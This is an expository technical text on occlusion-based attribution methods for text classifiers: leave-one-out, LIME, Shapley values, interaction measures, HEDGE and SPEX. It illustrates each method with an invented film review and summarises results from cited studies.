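The best unit size can depend on how a method produces its scores. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces statements by AI agents back to the earlier conversation turns they rely on. The correct answers in its test are whole turns, so the test doesn't favor sentences by design, unlike Rychener and colleagues' benchmark. The paper combines its tracing procedure with three attribution methods and compares sentence units with word units on two datasets of agent conversations.

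| Attribution method | Source of the scores | Better units |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | attention weights, averaged over the network | sentences |
| AT2 | attention weights, with a learned weighting | sentences on one dataset, mixed results on the other |
| AttnTrace | attention weights from repeated runs on random parts of the text | words |

With average attention, using sentences as units improved the F1 score for links between turns by 0.16 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attention's tendency to concentrate on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, which matters less when a whole sentence gets one score. With AttnTrace, using words improved F1 by 0.07 on the second dataset and increased the share of original sources found by 28 percentage points. Word units allowed finer control over what each run included but took far more runs.

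AttnTrace is the closest of the three to occlusion because it leaves out parts of the text and runs the model again. The result therefore suggests that sentences may not help occlusion, even though they help attention-based methods. But it comes from only 122 statements and one language model, and none of the tasks was text classification.

### Balancing stability against detail

Masking whole sentences instead of single words has advantages for long texts. It takes fewer runs of the classifier, usually leaves readable text, and can make a highlight more informative by including context. In an example from Rychener and colleagues, a word-based explanation of a negative film review highlights "worst", while a sentence-based one shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay. They suggest that words may still be preferable for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs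 for very long ones.

But a highlighted sentence doesn't show which of its words mattered. A developer who suspects that a safety filter reacts to "kill" in "How do I kill this process on my server?" can't test that suspicion with a highlight on the whole question. In the invented review, a highlight on the second sentence could mean that the classifier responds to "superb", to "cast" or to the absence of a verb.

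Removing whole sentences can also make the decisive evidence look larger than it is. Zafar and colleagues removed the top-ranked text from film reviews until BERT's prediction changed, which took 15% of the text when they removed tokens but 61% when they removed sentences. They attribute this to important words being spread over the whole review, so that nearly every sentence containing one has to go. Some of the difference may also arise because scattered gaps make the text look strange, which can itself change a prediction. Either way, the sentence scores don't show that the classifier needed most of the review.

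When phrases are masked one at a time, stability seems a fairly weak reason to mask whole sentences instead, since repeated runs agree anyway and most of the evidence comes from methods that sample combinations. Keeping the text natural is a stronger reason, but masking a well-chosen phrase often does that too. Phrases are therefore a reasonable default for texts of a few sentences, with sentences as a first pass over longer documents.

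Reporting more than one level is better still. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) does this in its audit of models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. It uses whole words as the main units because people read words, and the model's own tokens as a check, because tokenizers often break up terms such as a blood pressure of 68/40.

Scoring the invented review's two sentences, four phrases and ten words takes only 17 runs of the classifier, including the one on the full text. Comparing the levels shows that the second sentence scores 3 although every phrase in it scores 0, so the classifier must be using something in that sentence that masking any single phrase does not remove.

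## When two phrases carry the same evidence

Deleting either "superb" or "wonderful" from the invented review leaves the logit at 3, because the rule for praise applies if either word is present. Deleting both lowers it to 0. This is an example of redundancy, where two or more units supply the same evidence and removing any one of them doesn't change the output.

Redundancy is probably common in real reviews, because people who love a film tend to say so more than once. A review with one word of praise gets a clear highlight on that word, but a review with ten may get no highlights, even though the classifier has more evidence for its prediction.

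Two phrases sometimes look redundant only because the classifier is so confident that removing one barely changes the probability. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two warning signs from a medical note lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Measuring the change in log-odds solves that problem, but it doesn't help with "superb" and "wonderful", because the second word of praise adds nothing to the log-odds either.

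### Needed, enough, or merely involved

A reader might take a highlighted phrase to mean that the prediction needs it, that it would be enough to produce the prediction by itself, or that it plays some part. One of these can be true of a phrase while another is false.

| Word | Loss in logits when removed | Logit when it is the only word | Can it ever change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 2 | yes |
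| "wonderful" | 0 | 2 | yes |
| "not" | 3 | −1 | yes |
| "bad" | 1 | −3 | yes |
| "plot" | 0 | −1 | no |

The leave-one-out score, shown in the first column of numbers, measures only whether the prediction depends on the word when the rest of the review is present. It doesn't distinguish "superb", which is enough for a positive prediction on its own, from "plot", which never matters. "Not" has the highest score, but on its own it leaves the logit at −1, the same as an empty text.

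Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *One Fact, Many Places* for models that answer questions about long documents. They also point out that if two passages state the same fact, no combination of masks reveals which of them the model read.

### Masking phrases together

The most direct remedy is to mask phrases in pairs. Among the 45 pairs of words in the invented review, "superb" and "wonderful" stand out because removing both lowers the logit by 3 points, while removing either one alone doesn't change it (this is usually called a negative interaction). A 200-word text has 19,900 pairs, so a single explanation takes many runs. Masking pairs also misses the effect if a third word, say "brilliant", satisfies the same rule, because the logit would drop only when all three are masked.

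Masking whole sentences works for the invented review, but it would fail if the reviewer had praised the acting at the start and the cast at the end.

Another option is to group phrases that say the same thing, wherever they appear, and mask them together. Yuan and colleagues tested this on six-page extracts from reports and similar documents, each stating a fact in at least two places. They first covered the passage that human annotators had marked as the source of the answer, then covered every passage that stated the fact. Depending on the model, 41–56% of initially correct answers survived the first mask but not the second. Masking only the marked passage would have suggested that these answers didn't depend on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the pattern was the same in all four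 models.

Yuan and colleagues also automated the search for copies. A model writes the fact in one sentence, and a keyword search collects passages that might repeat it. The model then checks each passage, and the program masks those that pass. This closed 78% of the gap between masking one passage and masking every copy the annotators had found. Masking every block of text that contained a keyword, without the check, removed the answers at least as effectively, but masked three times the area and changed more answers that had nothing to do with copies.

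The models in these tests wrote answers rather than classifying text. A person can verify that two passages in a document are copies by checking that they state the same fact. Phrases are redundant to a classifier if the network treats them as interchangeable, even though their meanings may differ. Grouping phrases by meaning is a sensible first guess for a review, but it could miss a classifier that treats "superb" and, for example, a famous director's name as the same evidence.

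### Removing phrases one after another

The analyst can leave each phrase out after scoring it, rather than putting it back, and then score the remaining phrases again. Once "superb" is gone, the score of "wonderful" rises from 0 to 3. This reveals the redundancy, but the credit depends on the order of removal. If the analyst removed "wonderful" first, "superb" would get the 3 points.

The order of removal affects the losses for other words too. Removing "not", "bad", "superb" and "wonderful" in that order gives losses of 3, −2, 0 and 3. In any order, the losses must add up to 4, the difference between the scores of the full review (3) and an empty text (−1). Always removing the highest-scoring word next doesn't solve the problem, because once "not" is gone, "superb", "wonderful" and all the neutral words tie at 0. The procedure may then remove several words like "plot" before it reaches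 either word of praise.

A model may also rely more on other evidence when the evidence it relies on most is missing. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to answer 15 survey questions as people described by 31 attributes, such as age, health and personal values. For each question, they identified which attributes best predicted the model's answers. When they withheld the best predictor, the second-best became the best predictor for 13 of the 15 questions. They interpret this as one cue substituting for another.

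That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runner-up would usually move up even if the model used it the same way as before. Suchecki and Florès ran a better test in a later experiment with 1,000 descriptions. They withheld the top three attributes together and measured how much of the variation in answers the other 28 explained, in units of the variance of real people's answers. The other 28 explained 0.184 when the model saw all 31 attributes and 0.230 when the top three were missing. The model relied more on the remaining attributes, but this replaced only about 19% of what the top three had contributed beyond the others.

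The study is only loosely similar to occlusion, since it tested a chatbot playing roles and used regressions over many descriptions. If classifiers behave similarly, a leave-one-out score will tend to understate how much the model uses a phrase when the phrase is present.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, approach the problem from the other side. They look for the smallest set of words that is enough for the decision when everything else is masked, which they call a sufficient input subset. The user first sets a threshold that the output must reach. The search then works as follows:

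1. Mask the word whose removal leaves the output highest, and repeat until no words are left.
2. Go back through the words in reverse, starting with the last one masked, and restore them until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form a sufficient set.
3. Mask that set for good and search the remaining text for another.
4. Stop when the remaining text no longer reaches the threshold.

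With the invented classifier's logit threshold set to 1, the search finds two sets, "superb" and "wonderful", because either word alone gives a logit of 2. The remaining eight words give 0, so the search stops. These sets describe the praise much better than two scores of 0, but they leave out "not", the word with the highest leave-one-out score.

The result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 3, the logit of the full review, one word of praise is no longer enough without "not bad". The smallest sufficient sets are then "superb, not, bad" and "wonderful, not, bad". These overlap, and the method allows each word in only one set, so it returns one set and drops the other word of praise. Which word it drops depends on how the program breaks ties.

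Sufficient sets also cannot explain decisions a classifier makes by default. The invented classifier gives an empty text a logit of −1, so it labels the text negative. With a required lead of 1, "The plot is bad." has no sufficient set for "negative", because the classifier reaches that lead without any words. Carter and colleagues accept this, arguing that it is hard to say what is responsible for a decision the model would reach anyway.

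The researchers tested the method on recurrent networks that predicted ratings from beer reviews. In one review, they found three separate sets of words, each enough for the network to rate the aroma positively. They also ranked words by other methods, including leave-one-out scores, and kept as many of the top words as their own sets contained. With only those words, the network's output often fell far below the threshold. Reaching it required considerably larger sets, which included many unimportant words. The models are old, but with any classifier, a leave-one-out ranking doesn't measure how strongly a word supports a prediction by itself.

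The search takes more runs than ordinary occlusion because every step tries each remaining word. Finding the first set takes 55 runs for a ten-word text and 20,100 for a 200-word text. The final sets are also very short, and experiments by Feng and colleagues show that a classifier may be confident about such fragments for no good reason.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the search with an average over many masked copies. A program makes several hundred copies of the text, each with a random selection of units masked, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then looks for a set of scores that predicts the outputs by simple addition. The prediction for a copy is a constant plus the scores of the units that are still present:

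g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if unit *i* is present and 0 if it is masked, and *φᵢ* is the unit's score. The program chooses the scores that make this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + α · Σ φᵢ²

The weight *π* is larger for copies that are closer to the original text, which makes the explanation local. In Delaunay's version, it depends on the cosine distance between the mask and the full text. The second term keeps the scores from becoming extreme when there are few copies.

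Suppose each word of the invented review has a 50% chance of being kept, all copies count equally, and there are enough copies to make the second term negligible. "Superb" makes a difference of 3 in the half of the copies where "wonderful" is missing and no difference in the other half, so it scores 1.5. "Wonderful" also scores 1.5, so both redundant words now show up in the explanation. "Not" matters only in the half of the copies that contain "bad" and scores 1.5, while "bad" scores −0.5.

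### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a text, the members are the units and the winnings are the classifier's output. Imagine adding the units to an empty text one at a time in random order. A unit's Shapley value is the change in output when it arrives, averaged over every possible order:

φ(u) = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S with u) − f(S)]

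The sum runs over every set *S* of units that doesn't include *u*, |*S*| is the number of units in *S*, and *n* is the total number of units. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the units in *S* come before *u*.

Only four words matter in the invented classifier, so the other six can be ignored. "Superb" contributes 3 whenever it is added before "wonderful". In those cases, the set of words already added is empty (weight 1/4), "not" alone (1/12), "bad" alone (1/12), or both "not" and "bad" (1/12). These weights add up to 1/2, so the value of "superb" is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

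| Word | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 1.5 |
| "wonderful" | 0 | 1.5 |
| "not" | 3 | 1.5 |
| "bad" | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the classifier's scores on the full text and the empty text, here 3 − (−1) = 4. The leave-one-out scores also add up to 4, by coincidence, because they count one 3-point rule twice and miss another 3-point rule.

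The leave-one-out score is the part of the Shapley sum in which the unit is added last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses a single combination and ignores the rest. The part in which the unit is added first shows what it does alone. Averaging over all positions shows whether a unit contributes, but not whether it is enough alone or whether it is needed. For example, "superb", "wonderful" and "not" all have a Shapley value of 1.5, although either word of praise is enough without the other and "not" is needed but not enough.

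The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the n units, which takes 2ⁿ runs. That is 1,024 runs for ten words, about a million for 20 phrases, and infeasible for 200 words. One manageable alternative is to average over randomly drawn orders of the units, often pairing each order with its reverse. In the invented review, a single pair gives the exact values in 20 runs instead of 1,024, because each rule involves at most two words and each of those words comes before the other in one of the two orders. Rules that involve more words need more orders. Suchecki and Florès used 48 random orders and their reverses for 31 attributes, which have more than two billion subsets.

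KernelSHAP, another common approach, fits the same kind of additive formula as LIME but with weights that lead to Shapley values:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

Here *k* is the number of units present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *n*. Delaunay used up to 512 masked copies per text. On the faster models in the audit, an explanation took 1.3–3.2 seconds.

The same audit includes a redundancy test on models that choose from a fixed list of answers, a task close to ordinary text classification. Delaunay added a rule to the question that told the model to label a routine medical note "immediate" if it contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". In 28 of the 86 cases, the rule named two or three code words, any of which was enough. An analysis of how pairs of words affected each other recovered these either-or rules 57–82% of the time, depending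 on the model, when KernelSHAP used probabilities, and 89–100% of the time when it used log-odds from the same runs. Averaging over masked copies can miss redundancy if the output is close to its ceiling.

Leave-one-out is still defensible for a quick first look. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared it with Shapley values for choosing which retrieved passages to give a language model, and judged it reasonable when computation is limited but not when accuracy and robustness matter more.

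### When many phrases share the credit

Shapley values reveal redundant evidence by dividing the credit among the copies, so each share becomes very small when there are enough of them. The table shows each word's score when any one of several words in the text is enough to satisfy the rule for praise. The LIME scores again assume even chances and equal weights.

| Interchangeable words | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley | Masking all of them |
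|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 3 |

With ten words of praise, each has a Shapley value of 0.3 and ranks well below "not" at 1.5, although the praise as a whole is worth twice as much as "not". LIME scores each word of praise even lower, because the word makes a difference only when all nine others are missing, which happens in one copy out of 512. Giving more weight to copies close to the original, as LIME normally does, would lower the score further. A tool that highlights only the top three words would include at most two of the ten words of praise if it used Shapley values or LIME. Leave-one-out scores would not distinguish any of the ten from neutral words like "plot".

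Yuan and colleagues observed the same kind of dilution with ContextCite, which, like LIME, fits a linear formula to the results of random masks. When the document contained a copy of the relevant passage, the original passage received about a third of its usual score. All the copies together received roughly the usual score.

Redundant features don't always split credit so evenly. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) added redundant copies of features to malware classifiers, which read properties of programs rather than sentences. In one type of model, the original features' total credit fell by almost exactly half, from 4.08 to 2.06, and predictions were unaffected. In another, some groups of features lost more than 80–90% of their credit, while others lost little or gained.

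Adding up the scores of redundant phrases mostly fixes the problem for Shapley values, because ten shares of 0.3 add back up to 3. The same sum is only 0.06 for LIME and 0 for leave-one-out. With all three methods, the analyst must already know which phrases carry the same evidence.

Both averaging methods also depend on texts with large gaps. Shapley values give the same total weight to each possible number of missing units, so for a 200-word review, about half of the weight falls on texts with at least 100 words missing. Ordinary occlusion removes only one unit at a time, so it is less exposed to missingness bias.

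A comparison on satellite data suggests that changing how gaps are filled can cancel out the advantage of Shapley values over occlusion. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) ranked the inputs of crop classifiers by both methods, filling gaps with zeros. It then restored the inputs in ranked order, starting from the top, and measured how quickly the output recovered. With zeros in the remaining gaps, Shapley values scored 0.641 and occlusion 0.556, where higher is better. With values sampled from other data, the scores were 0.386 and 0.411. In a second set of results, Shapley values were only slightly ahead, at 0.397 to 0.389. The inputs were not text, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a language model.

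### What a duplicate should score

The disagreement between these methods is partly about how a good explanation should treat repeated evidence. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a score of zero as a failure. In their example, three AI agents each give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the team with 14 points, so each agent has a leave-one-out score of 0 but a Shapley value of 14/3.

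In a test with four agents working on medical questions, the correlation between the leave-one-out ranking and the exact Shapley ranking was 0.44. It fell to 0 in a redundant version of the test, as one would expect if every leave-one-out score is zero, leaving nothing to rank. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers, but the measured correlations don't carry over because agents can react to each other in ways that phrases in a text can't.

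Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take nearly the opposite view. They object to methods that give repeated instructions extra credit, since this could make a claim look well supported because someone pasted it into a prompt several times. Their score, RISE, measures how much information a passage provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero.

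RISE fits badly with the example that Sengupta and colleagues use to motivate it. Two people tell a visitor to turn left, a third gives different directions, and the visitor turns left. Sengupta and colleagues say that an explanation should mainly credit the first person and give the second almost no credit. But each of the first two people adds nothing to what the other said, so RISE would credit neither of them for the turn.

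The experiments used small models that generate text, not classifiers. In 30 prompts with overlapping passages, GPT-2's attention weights spread credit across the overlap and scored 0.84 on a measure where lower is better. RISE and leave-one-out both scored 0.014. They also tied on a test that removes the highest-ranked passages, so these prompts provide no evidence that RISE improves on plain occlusion. In a separate test with duplicated text, RISE scored 0.50 and a masking method scored 0.73, but attention did better than both at 0.29. This comparison is hard to rely on because the paper elsewhere reports scores between 0.06 and 0.10 for RISE on the same measure.

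In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) make a third proposal, that an input should score the same whether or not a duplicate of it is present. They developed this for images, sensor readings and tables, but it is easy to apply to the invented review. Without "wonderful", "superb" scores 3 under both methods. With "wonderful" restored, the Shapley value of "superb" falls to 1.5 and its leave-one-out occlusion score falls to 0, so both methods fail the requirement, occlusion by more.

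Treating the two words as one unit avoids the choice between these standards. As a unit, "superb" and "wonderful" have a leave-one-out score and a Shapley value of 3. An analyst who suspects that several phrases repeat the same point can test them as a group with one extra run, even if they are far apart in the text.

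## When the effect of a phrase depends on another

Deleting "bad" from the invented review lowers the logit by 1, even though one of the classifier's rules subtracts 2 for "bad". This happens because "not" is also in the text. Two phrases interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The usual measure compares four versions of the text:

I(a, b) = f(x) − f(x without a) − f(x without b) + f(x without both)

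| Pair | Full review | Without the first | Without the second | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "superb", "wonderful" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| "not", "superb" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A positive interaction means the two phrases together raise the output by more than the sum of their effects when each appears without the other. A negative interaction means they raise it by less, which happens here because either word of praise can replace the other. "Not" and "superb" don't interact, because neither changes the other's effect.

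The interaction's sign depends on the label. For "negative", every sign in the last column flips, so "not" and "bad" have an interaction of −3. Here "not" cancels the evidence from "bad" rather than repeating it. A negative interaction can therefore mean either repetition or cancellation, and comparing the four outputs shows which it is.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. If two words of praise each add 2 to a logit that starts at −1, their interaction is zero in logits but −0.24 in probability.

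### What single scores leave out

Giving each word a single score assumes that the words' effects add up, but no such scores can reproduce all four logits for "not" and "bad". With both words masked, the logit is 2. Restoring only "not" leaves it at 2, so "not" should score 0. Restoring only "bad" lowers it to 0, so "bad" should score −2. Those scores predict a logit of 0 for the full review, but the actual logit is 3, and the error of 3 is exactly the interaction between the two words.

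Other scores only redistribute the error. LIME's scores of 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad" give the best least-squares fit to the four logits, but the fit is off by 0.75 on each.

This is also why "bad" has a leave-one-out score of 1 but a Shapley value of −0.5. It raises the logit by 1 when "not" is present and lowers it by 2 otherwise, which averages to −0.5. A reader can't tell from either score that "bad" can both raise and lower the logit.

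### Negation, intensifiers, contrast and distant evidence

Negation is the clearest case in real classifiers. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) compared two classifiers on a positive film review that contained the phrase "not a bad". A fine-tuned BERT treated the phrase as praise and predicted the right label. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, missed the connection between "not" and "bad" and predicted "negative" because of "bad". The two models differed in the same way on "never fails". Highlighting "bad" wouldn't explain the LSTM's mistake, because the problem was that "not" had too little effect on "bad".

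Intensifiers such as "very" have little sentiment of their own. Suppose the invented classifier subtracted another 1 whenever "very" and "bad" were both present. Then "very" would score −1 in "The plot is very bad." and look like a criticism, but it would score 0 in a review without "bad".

Contrast usually involves three parts. In "slow but charming", "but" may increase the weight of "charming", perhaps only because "slow" comes first. The pairwise formula can't separate these effects, but a three-way interaction can. It is the interaction of two phrases when the third is present, minus their interaction when the third is absent. Measuring it takes eight versions of the text.

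The interacting parts can also be far apart. Answering a question about two people might require one sentence from each person's biography, with neither useful alone. Most methods for finding interactions in text look mainly at neighboring words, so they would miss this interaction.

### Following a phrase through the network

Contextual decomposition, which W. James Murdoch and colleagues introduced for LSTMs in 2018, tries to isolate a phrase's own contribution without masking anything. It splits every number inside the network into β, the part that comes only from the phrase, and γ, the part that involves other words. In a layer that only multiplies and adds, the split is straightforward. An activation function σ, which bends its input, mixes the two parts, so the method averages two ways of measuring the phrase's share. Leaving out constant terms, this is:

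β′ = ½ [σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½ [σ(β) − σ(0)]

At the end, multiplying β by the classification weights gives the phrase's score. The scores of "not" and "bad" don't have to add up to the score of "not bad", so the method allows for interactions between words.

Jin and colleagues object that the score still depends on the surrounding words, because the formula includes γ, the contribution of those words. Suppose σ turns negative numbers into 0 and the phrase contributes β = 2. The phrase's share is 2 if the other words contribute γ = 1, but falls to 1 if they contribute γ = −3. A later version, agglomerative contextual decomposition, uses a simpler formula but has a similar problem in how it divides the constant terms.

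The objection matters because the surplus from combining two phrases is the score of the combination minus the scores of the parts. If the score of "bad" already reflects the "not" beside it, that subtraction doesn't isolate what the combination adds.

### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues' solution is to measure a phrase in many different surroundings. Their method, sampling and occlusion, works as follows:

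1. Choose a phrase *p* and hide the *N* words nearest to it.
2. Have a language model fill in those words *K* times, given the phrase and the rest of the text.
3. Run the classifier on each version twice, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place.
4. Average the *K* differences.

score(p) = (1/K) Σ [f(sampled surroundings with p) − f(sampled surroundings without p)]

The language model here replaces the words around the phrase, whereas OLM replaces the phrase itself. In the invented review, suppose "not" appears among the sampled neighbors of "bad" 10% of the time. Removing "bad" then lowers the classifier's output by 1 point in 10% of the samples and raises it by 2 points in the rest. The score for "bad" is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7, compared with 1 under ordinary occlusion. The new score matches the usual meaning of "bad" much better.

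The experiments used 20 samples of ten neighboring words, with two runs per sample, so each phrase took 40 runs. Jin and colleagues tested the scores on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They compared word scores with the weights of a simple classifier that adds up one number per word, and phrase scores with human ratings of each phrase's sentiment. The table shows the correlations.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
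|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with padding | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Agglomerative version | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampling | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Sampling helped both approaches, especially with BERT. Filling the surroundings with padding instead of sampled words did much worse. On a task of identifying the relation between two people or things, ordinary occlusion was already close behind with BERT, at 0.76 to 0.80, while contextual decomposition scored 0.01.

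These tests favor methods that recover the general meaning of a phrase. If a classifier had misunderstood "not bad", an accurate explanation of its behavior would differ from the human ratings and score worse. In a separate study, people ranked explanations by how much each one made them trust the model. Sampling and occlusion ranked significantly higher than the agglomerative method, but this doesn't show that its explanations are more accurate either.

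Making a score less dependent on context also makes it less specific to the text being explained. The −1.7 for "bad" describes the word's effect in texts like this one, but someone asking about this review may want the 1, because the review does contain "not". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves towards explaining a model's average behavior. The approach also leaves words outside the sampled region unchanged, so if "wonderful" were 50 words away from "superb", "superb" would usually still score 0.

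### Splitting a text where interaction is weakest

Chen and colleagues' method, HEDGE, uses interactions to choose the phrases and needs no parser. It starts with the whole text as one span. At each place where a span could be cut in two, it measures the interaction between the two sides, averaged over versions of the text with neighboring spans present or absent. It cuts where the interaction is weakest and repeats until only single words are left. In the resulting tree, words that depend on each other tend to stay together longest.

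As printed, the formula picks the lowest interaction, which is not always the one closest to zero. In the invented review, the first cut could fall between "not" and "bad" (an interaction of 3 logits), between the two sentences (0), or between "superb" and "wonderful" (−3). The formula would separate "superb" from "wonderful" first. With absolute values, it would first cut between the sentences, keeping both pairs together.

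HEDGE scores a span by masking everything else, whereas occlusion masks the span itself. The score is the probability of the predicted label minus the highest probability of any other label. "Superb" gets 0.76, but "plot" gets −0.46 because the invented classifier defaults to negative when a text has no evidence. Every score includes this default, so a reader could easily mistake a neutral word for a criticism.

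Chen and colleagues tested word scores by deleting the highest-scoring 20% of words and measuring how far the predicted label's probability fell. A larger fall indicates better scores.

| Method, explaining BERT | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.462 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.411 |

HEDGE did best, though only by a small margin on the short reviews. When the test deleted fewer words, leave-one-out sometimes did better. The test uses only the single words at the bottom of the tree, so it provides no evidence about the phrases.

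A second test examines the phrases more directly by scattering the words of the highest-scoring span through the text. If the words' effect depends on their being together, the probability should fall. For BERT, it fell by 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on long ones, compared with 0.020 and 0.050 for the LSTM. This suggests that BERT depended more on the arrangement of those words, although scattering them also makes the text less natural.

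In a third test, nine people guessed the LSTM's predictions on 100 long reviews. They saw each review with the top word or phrase from different explanations, and made a guess from each explanation. They were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 82% with leave-one-out. With HEDGE's explanations of BERT, the more accurate classifier, they were right only 75% of the time.

HEDGE can only split a text into continuous spans, so it can't join evidence from distant sentences. *PE* (2024) makes this criticism and adds that a later method without the restriction takes a long time to run.

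### Finding a few interactions in a long text

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, present a method that avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX, short for spectral explainer, writes the classifier's output as a Fourier expansion:

f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

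Here *S* is the set of units that are present. The sum runs over every set of units *T*, and F(T) is that set's coefficient. Masking or restoring one unit in *T* changes the sign of that set's term but not its size.

The invented review has ten words and therefore 1,024 coefficients, but only seven are nonzero. These belong to the empty set, the four words that matter, and the pairs "not, bad" and "superb, wonderful". The pairs have coefficients of 0.75 and −0.75. Multiplying these by 4 gives the interactions of 3 and −3 from the start of this section.

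With enough coefficients, an expansion like this can match any model on every masked version of a text, so an exact match is no evidence about how the model works. A close match with only a few terms is informative. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports such a match for language models answering short multiple-choice questions. In the related expansion it uses, the largest 3% or 5% of the interactions reproduced the models' outputs with little error.

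SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It runs the classifier on carefully chosen groups of masked texts. Each group collects the coefficients into a limited number of sums, and because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large one.
2. It repeats each group with certain units switched between masked and present. A coefficient changes sign in a pattern that depends on which units belong to its set, so the pattern identifies the set. SPEX chooses the switches using an error-correcting code from digital communications, which allows it to read the pattern despite interference from small coefficients.
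3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so the search continues until it finds nothing new.

The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but it is high even for short texts. At the setting Kang and colleagues used for their main results, a 200-word text takes 31,488 runs, compared with 201 for leave-one-out, and a 1,000-word text takes 43,008, compared with 1,001.

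The test measured how well each explanation predicts the model's output on 10,000 random maskings per text. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The sentiment classifier was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For the other two tasks, a version of Llama 3.2 answered questions that required arithmetic based on a passage (DROP) or facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA).

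| Task | Number of units | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Including interactions clearly improves the predictions, but the advantage shrinks on long texts. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, a method that fits every pair did slightly better than SPEX (0.59 versus 0.57). Random masking also removes about half the units, so the test is more informative about heavily masked texts than about the original with one phrase missing.

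In a HotpotQA text of 128 sentences, the extra runs revealed that the largest three-way interaction joined exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. GPT-4o mini was also tested on a trivial variant of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether it was true or false that "you should not pull the lever", the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the famous version of the puzzle.

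That interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They did test a finding about Llama 3.2 on the same puzzle. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. This was surprising because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever, which should help the model answer correctly. When they removed the sentence, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

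### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed by using another regularity. When a set of several units has a large interaction coefficient, its subsets usually have large coefficients too. They took the sets with the largest coefficients for 20 texts from each of two tasks and removed one unit at a time from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

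Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure because they test whether one unit is present and then whether another is. ProxySPEX masks random sets of units, runs the classifier, and trains many small trees to predict the outputs, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough on the tasks where Butler and colleagues checked.

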